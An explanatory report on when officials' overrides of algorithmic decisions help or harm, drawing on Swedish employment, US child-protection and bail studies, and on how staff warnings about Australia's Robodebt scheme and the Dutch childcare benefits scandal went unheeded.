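An agency could instead require officials to give a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation. Officials would then have less incentive to agree just to avoid the form. Someone reviewing an accepted IPIC recommendation currently can't tell from the acceptance whether the caseworker read the whole file or accepted the recommendation after a glance. A note such as "checked for new claims, none since March" would help show what the caseworker did, and the reviewer could verify it.

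Requiring officials to explain every decision, rather than only their rejections, creates much more work. If a caseworker handles 100 recommendations, rejects five and needs two minutes to write each reason, explaining only the rejections takes 10 minutes, while explaining every decision takes 200. A caseworker with a long queue would soon paste the same sentence into every file. The Home Office's monitoring tool generated the sentence automatically, so the file contained a reason for agreement even if nobody had thought about the case.

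Asking for reasons in a random tenth of acceptances would reduce the time the same caseworker spends on reasons to about 30 minutes in total, and the caseworker would still know that any acceptance might need defending. But accepting would still be easier on average than rejecting. To make the two equal, the agency would have to ask for reasons in only a tenth of rejections too, and it would then lose most of the explanations that reveal faults in its rules. Where a wrong acceptance can put someone in detention, the full 200 minutes may be justified.

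## Whether officials' overrides improve decisions

An official who overrides an automated result may correct a mistake or introduce one. Whether overrides help on balance depends on how often officials do each and how many mistakes the system makes.

### When overrides do more good than harm

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If staff have a detection rate of 60 percent, they correct 60 of those errors. If their false reversal rate is 5 percent, they also wrongly reverse 45 of the 900 correct results. Their 105 overrides reduce the number of wrong results from 100 to 85.

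More generally, let e be the share of automated results that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false reversal rate. Overrides reduce the number of errors when

d × e > f × (1 − e).

If 10 percent of automated results are wrong (e = 0.10) and staff correct 60 percent of those errors (d = 0.60), their overrides do more good than harm as long as they wrongly change less than about 6.7 percent of the correct results (f < 0.06 ÷ 0.90). Staff who wrongly change 7 percent do net harm, even though they catch most of the errors.

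The break-even point depends heavily on the system's accuracy. In this table, staff always catch 60 percent of errors and wrongly change 5 percent of correct results.

| Wrong results per 1,000 | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong results after overrides | Break-even false reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 | 15% |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 | 6.7% |
| 40 | 24 | 48 | 64 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 | 1.2% |

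If an agency improves its software and staff keep overriding it as before, overrides that used to help can start to do harm. In practice, the rates at which staff catch errors and spoil correct results would probably change too. Officials who ration their overrides, like the one in Pokharel and colleagues' model, would catch fewer errors but presumably also spoil fewer correct results, because they would save their overrides for the clearest cases.

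The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. Suppose the system decides whether to stop a benefit, and wrongly stopping one does five times as much harm as wrongly continuing one. If the 60 corrections restore benefits and the 45 mistakes let ineligible people keep theirs, the overrides prevent 300 units of harm and cause 45. Staff could wrongly change up to a third of the correct results before the overrides did net harm. But if the corrections end improper payments and the mistakes cut off eligible people, the overrides prevent 60 units and cause 225, and that limit falls to 1.3 percent. An agency could reasonably let one official restore a benefit but require a second opinion to stop one.

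The example also assumes that changing a wrong result always corrects it. With eight funding levels, as in Australian aged care, an official can notice that a level is wrong and still replace it with another wrong one.

### Swedish caseworkers and the algorithm

An agency rarely knows which of its results were wrong, so it can't just count good and bad overrides. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) estimates the effect of overrides at the Swedish Public Employment Service. The service uses a statistical model with 26 inputs to predict whether a jobseeker will find work. It recommends that people with good prospects search on their own and that others join a programme, such as job coaching, training or a language course. A caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score, talks to the jobseeker remotely and decides whether to follow it.

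Jobseekers book a free time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so they are assigned to caseworkers almost at random. If one caseworker's clients later do better than another's, the caseworkers' decisions are the likely cause, especially since private contractors provide the coaching and a separate unit monitors job searches. The data cover 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5 percent of these decisions.

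Rambjer first examined whether help went to the people who needed it most, measured by the share of jobseekers left to search alone who found full-time work within six months. If two caseworkers each leave 87 of 100 people to search alone, the one whose 87 find more jobs is better at recognising who can manage without help.

To compare caseworkers with the algorithm, Rambjer reconstructed the decisions it would have made. For each caseworker, she set the cutoff on the algorithm's score so that it would leave the same share of people to search alone. But some of those people had actually joined a programme, so nobody could observe how they would have fared without one. Rambjer dealt with this by using a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed for bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*:

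1. Take all the jobseekers whose scores are above the cutoff, whom the algorithm would leave to search alone.
2. For each caseworker, work out what share of this group they left to search alone, and how many of those people found work.
3. Draw a line through the caseworkers' results and extend it to a caseworker who leaves the whole group to search alone. The employment rate at that point is the estimate for the algorithm.

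This works only because caseworkers meet similar jobseekers, and it relies on the line having the right shape.

On this measure, caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points worse than the algorithm, and only 20 percent of them beat it. The algorithm was only 1.8 points better than choosing people at random, and caseworkers were half a point better than random, so their changes gave up almost three-quarters of the algorithm's advantage. The agency had weakened the algorithm by making its cutoffs depend on how long someone had been unemployed. Fewer than 5 percent of caseworkers did better than the original score would have without that change.

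Rambjer then compared caseworkers who often departed from the recommendations with those who seldom did. The average rate of departure reduced full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, relative to never departing. The estimated effect at 12 months was smaller and not statistically significant. Most of the six-month loss came from whom the caseworkers chose for programmes. Less of it came from their sending more people to programmes, which can delay a job search while people attend them.

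The study leaves out jobseekers aged 16 to 24 and those who went to local offices, often because they needed a translator or had no electronic ID. A caseworker's knowledge might be more useful for these jobseekers, whose circumstances may not fit a standard form.

### Poor predictions or different aims

A caseworker who departs from the algorithm may be bad at predicting who will find work, or may have a different goal. The government wants the service to help people at the highest risk of long-term unemployment, but also to increase employment overall. In their description of the project, Fredriksson and Rambjer point out that the algorithm ranks people only by risk, whereas caseworkers may pursue either aim.

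Rambjer's model shows how the two aims can conflict. Let y₀ be a person's chance of finding work alone and y₁ their chance with a programme. The value of giving them a place is

α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)(y₁ − y₀),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on need as opposed to benefit. Suppose a former welder has a 20 percent chance of finding work alone and 22 percent with a programme. A nurse who has just moved to the area has a 50 percent chance alone and 65 percent with a programme. The algorithm would give the only place to the welder, which is right if α is above about 0.30. If α is lower, the place should go to the nurse, and even a perfect prediction of risk would have picked the wrong person. Ranking by risk is sure to be best only if the programme's benefit always falls as a person's chance of finding work alone rises.

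The reasons caseworkers recorded are the best evidence of what they were trying to do. Caseworkers had to give a reason when the algorithm recommended job search assistance and they let the person search alone instead. Rambjer compared the share of these people who found work within six months with 55.6 percent, the estimated share if caseworkers had chosen at random.

| Reason for letting the person search alone | Cases | Employment compared with the benchmark |
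|---|---|---|
| Already has some work, or a job starting soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Likely to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already gets help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32 points lower |

Jobseekers whom caseworkers judged likely to find work did better than the benchmark, so Rambjer concludes that poor prediction can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is rough, because only 47 caseworkers gave this judgement as their reason and most of the jobseekers had been unemployed for longer than average.

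The other reasons are stronger evidence that caseworkers had aims other than judging need. Under the service's guidelines, people who sit on a company's board or already get help from elsewhere are ineligible for a programme. A caseworker who follows those guidelines looks like a poor judge of need, but may not have been judging need at all.

Different aims don't explain why employment fell, because caseworkers who put benefit ahead of need should have raised it. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers tried to pick people who would benefit but misjudged who would, or that the benefits take more than a year to appear. The recorded reasons don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only decisions to withhold a programme. In roughly 11,000 of the 17,600 departures, the caseworker instead chose a programme for someone the algorithm would have left to search alone.

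### A randomised trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found much better results in a large Colorado county. There, teams of about six social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical tool like the ones in Allegheny and Douglas counties scored each child from 1 to 20, based mainly on the family's history with child protection rather than the new allegation. Consulting the score was voluntary, and the tool did not recommend a decision.

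From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomized whether the teams could see each family's scores. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool had used. Among 3,431 children referred in the first year, hospital visits for injuries fell by 29 percent, from 21 to about 15 per 100 children. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. Grimon and Mills had not planned to restrict this analysis to the first year, but the main hospital results were similar for the full sample.

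The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better within each range of scores, not by investigating more families or more high-scoring ones. When teams could see the score, investigators found injuries on more of the children they visited, and children whom the teams decided not to investigate later came to less harm. With the score summarising the family's past, teams wrote more in their meeting notes about siblings, custody and recent changes, which may explain the better choices. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams noted uncertainty.

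Teams using the tool seem to have made sound decisions when they chose not to investigate children with high scores. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate later suffered far more harm than average. With the tool, teams chose not to investigate about as many children with that score, but those children fared not much worse than others the teams did not investigate. A rule requiring an investigation at a score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth, and Grimon and Mills expect that it would have prevented little further harm.

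The tool also appeared to reduce racial disparities. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. The overall gap roughly halved, but this change was not statistically significant. Only 170 Black children took part, and some comparisons involved as few as 23, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

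The trial randomised access to the tool, but not teams' freedom to disagree with it, so it is strong evidence that teams did better with the score than without it. It is weaker evidence that they did better than the score would have alone. The law ruled out testing the algorithm alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated its results under assumptions that favoured it. Child harm was still lower for teams with the tool than in this estimate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without the tool.

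### A screening tool whose effects faded

A similar tool had much less effect in another county in the western United States. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared morning meetings, where the county's software could display the risk score, with afternoon meetings, where it could not. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so this evaluation is not fully independent.

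After the tool launched in December 2021, teams that could see the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports. When they acted on such a report, they more often chose an informal assessment over a formal investigation. Decisions about higher-risk reports changed little. The effects then faded, even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams may have learned what they could from the score or begun to ignore it. The predictions may also have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic.

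The colour of the display may have mattered too. Reports just above the cutoff between orange and red were more likely to lead to an investigation than reports just below it, although their predicted risk was almost the same. Most of the other colour changes had no clear effect.

This evidence is much weaker than the Colorado trial. Morning teams acted on 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams on 37 percent, and the kinds of report also differed. The study's abstract describes a design for measuring how this gap changed when the tool was introduced, but according to its discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made that design impossible. The estimates also vary with the statistical model.

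Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did. They suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk report unless the team gives reasons for an override. In Grimon and Mills's trial, however, the high-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate were mostly not the ones who came to harm, which is some reason for caution.

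### Why the results differ

The studies don't contradict each other as much as they seem to, because they compare officials with different alternatives.

| Study | Comparison | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambjer | Caseworkers who saw a recommendation, against the algorithm alone | Finding work, and whether help went to those least likely to find it alone | Caseworkers did slightly worse |
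| Grimon and Mills | Teams with a score, against teams without one | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Less harm with the score |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Teams with a score, against teams without one | Which reports teams acted on | Small changes that faded |

Suppose officials get 60 percent of cases right alone, an algorithm gets 70 percent right, and officials who can see its advice get 65 percent right. A study like Grimon and Mills's would compare the 65 percent with the 60 and correctly find that the algorithm helped the officials. One like Rambjer's would compare it with the 70 and correctly find that the officials made decisions less accurate than the algorithm's alone. A manager needs the first comparison to decide whether to buy a tool and the second to decide whether to allow overrides.

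Whether overrides improve decisions also depends on what officials know. The Colorado teams heard the new allegation, which is often the most important fact in the case and which the tool ignored by design. The Allegheny call workers whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had a similar advantage because they could open the correct records. Swedish caseworkers sometimes knew equally useful facts, such as that a jobseeker had a job starting the following month. But they usually had only a remote meeting with a stranger to go on, and a person's manner in such a meeting may be a poor guide to how quickly they will find work.

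What a system predicts affects how much officials can improve on it. The child protection tools predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Some children at high risk of removal would gain little from an investigation, while a child with no history may urgently need one after a first report of abuse. Officials can therefore improve decisions by judging who needs an investigation now, even if the tool is better at predicting removals. The Swedish model left similar room for judgement, but caseworkers there did not use that room well.

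The choice of outcome can reverse the conclusion about whether a decision was right. Suppose a team investigates a family, the agency arranges help, and the child stays safely at home. The investigation counts as a success if the outcome is injury, but as a false alarm if the outcome is removal. Haim and Vaithianathan's comparison of the score with the teams therefore reflects less badly on the teams than it seems to, because developers built the tool to predict removals, while the teams had to apply a legal test to a new allegation.

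### The case against discretion

Angelova and colleagues found similar results among bail judges in a US city. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

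If most officials' overrides make decisions worse, agencies don't know in advance which few officials will improve them. Rambjer found no difference in pay or experience between the caseworkers who outperformed the algorithm and those who did not, though the successful ones departed from it less often. An agency could check each official's record, but the average caseworker in the study had only about 20 departures. Someone whose overrides were no better than a coin toss would get 12 or more out of 20 right about a quarter of the time.

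Discretion also makes results depend on who handles the case. Swedish caseworkers met similar jobseekers, but some left 71 percent of them to search alone and others 97 percent. Part of that range is due to chance, because some caseworkers made relatively few decisions, but a jobseeker's access to a programme clearly depended partly on which caseworker was free at the time. An algorithm can be wrong, but it produces the same result for two people with the same data. The variation among caseworkers supports the Australian government's argument that people with the same needs should get the same help.

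Officials' own biases can make this inequality systematic. The Swedish algorithm recommended programmes to 16 percent of immigrants and 7 percent of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than the difference in their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed it to 15 and 13 percent, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes, which lowered that group's employment. Caseworkers also gave men more places than women, whereas the algorithm had done the reverse, and Rambjer counts this as a new bias against women.

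Leaving a decision to a human doesn't guarantee individual attention either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites Dhami and Ayton's study of British bail decisions, in which simple decision trees using only a few facts modeled the decisions accurately. If officials follow a crude rule of their own, an agency that lets them override a better rule gets worse decisions and still no individual attention. The people affected also can't inspect the officials' rule, because nobody has written it down.

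### How far appeals and audits answer it

Appeals and audits can check overrides as well as automated results. If an agency keeps the original result, the official's decision and the reason for it, an auditor can assess whether the change was justified. Rambjer's study is one such check, and it was possible only because the employment service had kept the algorithm's scores.

Appeals catch only some bad overrides. A jobseeker who loses a place in a programme has a reason to complain, but one who gets a place by mistake does not, and the person who would otherwise have had it may never find out. Favouritism will therefore seldom lead to an appeal. An audit can find it by checking a sample of all overrides, including those in the jobseeker's favour. But audits usually come after the decision has taken effect, so they can't undo the months someone has already spent unemployed.

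Auditors can also learn more from the reasons for overrides than from the records of individual officials. They can learn little about one caseworker from twenty overrides, but the Swedish table includes 1,164 cases in which someone had work or a job lined up, and those people did far better than the benchmark. The agency could keep allowing overrides for that reason, or add a question about work to the algorithm. It could require stronger evidence for overrides based on a caseworker's general impression that someone will cope. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* likewise singles out errors in the data and unusual facts as grounds for an override.

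Banning overrides would not necessarily make treatment equal, because officials may adjust the inputs instead, as some Ontario caseworkers did. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research in a police department and a criminal court that found discretion similarly moved to where it was less visible and less accountable. A ban would also leave every wrong automated result in place until someone appealed, which is a serious drawback if the system makes many errors.

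The evidence on bail judges doesn't show that officials in general should lose the power to override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges that found suggestive evidence that the better judges were picking out the relevant signals. Agencies might be able to teach this skill, or to send doubtful cases to officials who have it. But an agency that claims its officials improve on the algorithm should have to show that they do, because the typical official in both Sweden and the bail courts did not improve on it.

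### Being heard by someone who can act

Accuracy is only one reason to let officials change a result. Swedish caseworkers must let jobseekers explain why they disagree with a decision, and should consider whether those reasons affect the assessment. If the caseworker still wants to assign a programme, a jobseeker who refuses it risks losing benefits. The conversation can matter to the jobseeker even if it doesn't improve the prediction.

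The 195 people who avoided a programme by declining it had an employment rate 32 percentage points below the benchmark, so accepting their refusals was a very poor way to identify people who could manage alone. This doesn't mean that accepting them did harm, because people who decline help may have poor prospects with or without it, and the study can't show how they would have done in a programme. A jobseeker might also decline in order to care for a sick parent, and a caseworker could respect that choice while expecting it to delay a job.

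A correction can also be accurate without anyone being heard. If a caseworker notices a wrong income figure and fixes it before the letter goes out, the claimant gets the right amount and never knows there was a problem. None of these studies measured whether people felt heard, so an agency can't use their findings on accuracy to judge how much a hearing is worth.

A hearing is only a courtesy if the official can't act on what the person says. Australian aged care assessors, for example, can listen sympathetically but can't raise a funding level if the answers it is based on are correct. Officials shouldn't change results whenever someone objects, though, because a persuasive claimant would then do better than a shy one with the same needs. An official with the power to change a result can still check the objection against the evidence and explain why the result should stand.

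## What happens when staff report that the system itself is wrong

An official who overrides a wrong result helps one person, but if a faulty rule produced that result, the rule will keep producing wrong results, often for people whose officials never notice. The call workers in Allegheny County, for example, corrected many wrong scores, but the technical fault that caused them remained. A fault is fixed only when someone reports it and someone else changes the system.

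Such a warning has to get through four steps:

1. Someone records the fault in a form that others can find and check.
2. The record reaches a person with authority over the system.
3. That person has to answer, either by fixing the fault or by explaining why there isn't one.
4. The agency pauses the affected cases while the question is open. If the fault is real, it reopens the cases it has already decided.

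An agency may have a good process for escalating difficult cases but none for reporting faults in the system itself. For example, the escalation process that the Australian health department has pointed to in aged care is for complex cases. A manager can settle such a case and close the file without asking whether other people have the same problem.

### How Robodebt turned yearly income into debts

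Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian government's scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 under four successive official names, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind it.

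Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led a royal commission into the scheme and reported in July 2023. Her overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains the calculation, which followed fixed rules. The system compared the income a person had declared with what employers had reported to the tax office, and prompted the person to explain any difference online. If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. But by law, the benefit depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

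Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $26,000 in total. She then lost her job and spent 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. If her employer gave the whole year as her period of work, the system spread the $26,000 over 26 fortnights and treated her as having earned $1,000 in each.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit was $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. On the averaged figures, she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight while unemployed. The system would calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. With the scheme's 10 percent penalty, she would be billed $6,435 even though she owed nothing.

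Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. The Department of Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that in a 2014 analysis, just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had calculated manually. Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that differs from the correct calculation this often needs a human check.

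### The checks that the scheme removed

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to review a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, require the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The woman in the example would probably have cleared up the discrepancy in one phone call.

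Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old rate, officers would have needed 43 years to review them, so the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. People had to show that they didn't owe a debt, instead of an officer having to establish that they did. Some had to do this for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff designing the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

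Many people never responded to the agency, perhaps because they had moved or thought their dealings with it were over. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people contacted the agency. Officials defended averaging as a "last resort", but by 27 January 2017 the department had used it to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those subject to the online system.

That year the minister, Alan Tudge, responded to public criticism by requiring a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. This put an official back in the process but did not change the method. Averaging was unlawful, and an official applying it by hand would get the same wrong answer as the computer. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations.

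### What Colleen Taylor told her managers

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, had done reviews under the old process. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk that the new process didn't gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy or calculate a debt. She then took her concerns to an assistant director and a director. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her warning that staff were being asked to "ignore evidence that no debt exists".

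In January 2017, when the news was full of reports of false debts, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff to say that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled and that there had been "a very dramatic change" in the previous 18 months. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor said she had only ever raised concerns internally and was writing directly to make sure her words reached Campbell. The Department of Social Services' press release *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* later praised her for saying that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers".

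Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. The royal commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with her concerns.

Taylor's written warning reached the department's most senior official, but nobody had to respond to its substance. Officials could easily have tested her claim by taking some files with complete payslips and calculating each debt both ways. They had made a similar comparison in 2014.

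After the 2015 pilots, staff drafted a brief for Campbell about the results, but according to an email, the general manager, Mark Withnell, had said it was not going to her. The commission thought that Campbell had either heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or had not heard them because officials were afraid to give her bad news.

Several other frontline staff say they objected. Jeannie-Marie Blake, who worked on an early pilot, wrote in The Guardian that those who raised concerns were told to "resign, transfer or comply". An unnamed official in the Blue Mountains Gazette's *They don't care about average Australians* said managers wanted savings and weren't interested in what staff thought. *Whistleblower*, a petition by the campaign group GetUp, cited a staff member who said managers had directed workers to ignore the system's errors. The staff union wrote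 to ministers and executives from early 2017 but received little meaningful response.

The commission cautioned that the staff it heard from might not be typical, which is reasonable, since people with bad experiences have more reason to give evidence. But Taylor had correctly described the central fault more than three years before the government admitted it.

### Protecting staff who raise faults

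Staff who expect to be punished may never report a fault. Blake has made a legal claim about how her employer treated her. According to HR Leader, she alleges that a director warned her, before she testified to the royal commission, that untrue evidence could cost her job. She also alleges that managers checked more of her work afterwards, and that when she asked why, her team leader said he had "just been told to". Her allegations illustrate why reprisals are hard to prove. Managers are supposed to check people's work, so extra checking can be either a punishment or ordinary supervision.

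Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 prohibits reprisals against public officials who report wrongdoing through approved channels. It doesn't cover someone who merely disagrees with government policy. That exclusion is sensible in principle, but a warning about an automated system can easily look like a policy complaint. For example, an official who reports that a calculation produces debts that don't exist is making a claim that someone can check, but a manager might hear it as an opinion that the government shouldn't chase those debts.

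Protecting staff from reprisals doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their warnings. Taylor doesn't appear to have suffered a reprisal, but the department did nothing about the fault she reported. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* reports that she received a Medal of the Order of Australia for trying to intervene.

### Legal advice that officials kept from view

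Lawyers and policy officials gave more formal warnings, with no more success. In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. David Mason, a policy official there, called the proposal "flawed" for the same reason. In January 2015 his colleague Andrew Whitecross strongly advised against it.

The Department of Human Services dealt with this objection by removing averaging from its description of the scheme. The proposal ministers considered in March 2015 said the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. Ministers who knew only what was in the proposal had no reason to ask whether averaging was legal.

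Over the next few years, officials received more legal advice on the same question.

| Date | Source | Advice on averaging | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at Social Services | It may be inconsistent with the law | Left averaging out of the proposal to ministers |
| Early 2017 | One of the same lawyers | It is acceptable "as a last resort" | Used the advice to defend the scheme |
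| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | It is not permissible | Left the advice as a draft |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor | It has no basis in statute for someone with irregular income | Tried to end a court case without a ruling and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | It cannot prove a debt without other evidence | Stopped relying on it alone in November |

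The commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced the lawyer who wrote the 2017 advice. The Department of Social Services at first gave only that advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. When the Ombudsman pressed for more, officials handed over the 2014 advice and falsely said the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman was supposed to be an independent check, but depended on the departments for the evidence. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal.

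The 2018 advice existed because Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, was persistent. She had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. Her superiors declined her request for outside legal advice, but a branch manager, Allyson Essex, later came to share her doubts and had the advice commissioned. After it arrived, Lumley compiled a folder with a chronology and all the earlier advice, and asked again in December what was happening. Essex had not had the advice finalised or told the minister about it, although the department had paid the law firm's invoice.

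The department normally let whoever requested legal advice decide what to do with it. A manager who received unwelcome advice therefore had to choose between ignoring it and starting a row with her superiors. The commission suspected that Essex had put off that choice until she left the department.

### Tribunal rulings applied to one person at a time

People with a Robodebt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it, and several won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data couldn't prove that a debt existed. He told the department to recalculate the person's debt from fortnightly salary records.

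The department did not appeal. One of its lawyers examined the ruling and found no legal error. The department complied with rulings like this for the people who had brought the cases, but kept averaging everyone else's income.

The department argued that tribunal members disagreed with one another about averaging, so it was entitled to continue. This argument has some merit, because a ruling at this level of the tribunal did not bind other members, and an agency that changed its methods after every loss would change them constantly. But if the department thought Carney was wrong, it could have appealed and got a ruling from a higher level. The law also required the government to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when applying its policy. It is hard to see how the department could find no error in the ruling and also treat it as irrelevant to thousands of debts calculated the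 same way.

An appeal would also have attracted attention. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with Robodebts generally didn't know about the rulings. In 2018 the Department of Social Services dropped an appeal against another adverse ruling. A lawyer had pointed out in a memo that the appeal would make the question of legality public and threaten the "whole approach".

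The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) gives a more mundane explanation. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed appeals, testified that her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though the staff had other work. But nobody needed to read all 13,000, because staff had already summarised the ones about Robodebt. Bundy passed the summaries to the department's chief lawyer in April and May 2017.

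### The opinion that ended averaging

There is no documented case of a frontline warning stopping Robodebt. The nearest thing to a successful internal warning was a September 2019 opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. It reached much the same conclusion as the Clayton Utz draft had 13 months earlier, so the strength of the argument can't explain why the opinion worked.

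The government was now being sued, and managers had to answer the court, though they could leave Taylor's email or Lumley's folder unanswered indefinitely. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and Deanna Amato followed in June. The department tried to avoid a ruling in Masterton's case by recalculating her debt to zero, but it couldn't be sure of doing this with every claimant. By October, another lawyer had advised that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim.

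The opinion also came from someone who was hard to dismiss, and the Attorney-General told colleagues he agreed with it. But the department had taken five months to ask for it, and waited another five weeks before telling its minister, Stuart Robert. On 19 November 2019 Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

This did not immediately help people who already had such debts. According to HR Career's *Audit reveals robodebt tail*, the Ombudsman found that the agency, by then called Services Australia, kept collecting for some months on debts it knew were probably unlawful. The agency had accepted that the method was wrong but had not paused all the cases it had decided that way.

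### The cost, and later findings about officials

The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. A class action settlement included $112 million in compensation, according to Victoria Legal Aid. The scheme was supposed to save $4.77 billion, but it saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million, for a net loss of $565 million.

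These sums do not measure people's distress. The commission knew of several people with alleged Robodebts who had died by suicide. Their deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but they did not lead either department to review the scheme.

*Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (The New Daily, 2024) reported that a public service inquiry had found 12 current and former officials breached their code of conduct 97 times. The inquiry named Campbell and her successor, Renee Leon. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, then opened an investigation in April 2025.

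The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while the proposal for ministers was being prepared. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

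Wilson herself had raised concerns about averaging in January 2015. Two years later, the legal advice behind those concerns had become evidence that her department had let an unlawful scheme go ahead. Officials who ignore a warning will find it more embarrassing to admit later that it was right, so it helps to require them to respond early.

The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations because the government had already changed its budget process and its rules on cooperating with the Ombudsman. Those changes make it harder to mislead ministers or an investigator, but they don't guarantee that a compliance officer like Taylor will get a proper answer.

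### The Palmen memo in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a warning came from someone better placed than Taylor. The tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of parents who used it, in a case officials called CAF 11 Hawaii. In early March 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, ruled that the authority had broken the law.

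Sandra Palmen's job was to make sure the benefits department followed the law, and her manager had asked her to look into the case. Days after the ruling, she wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted reprehensibly. She advised it to change course completely and compensate the parents. According to Nextens, the memo also said that some parents' objections had gone unanswered for about two years and that officials had used the wrong legal grounds to stop benefits.

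The management team discussed the memo on 14 March. Records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, show that the team then set up a working group to look into compensation and talk to the parents' lawyer. Managers also wanted to wait for the result of the national ombudsman's investigation. They did not follow Palmen's advice. Neither the meeting nor the working group required anyone to say whether she was right, and the parents went on waiting for their money.

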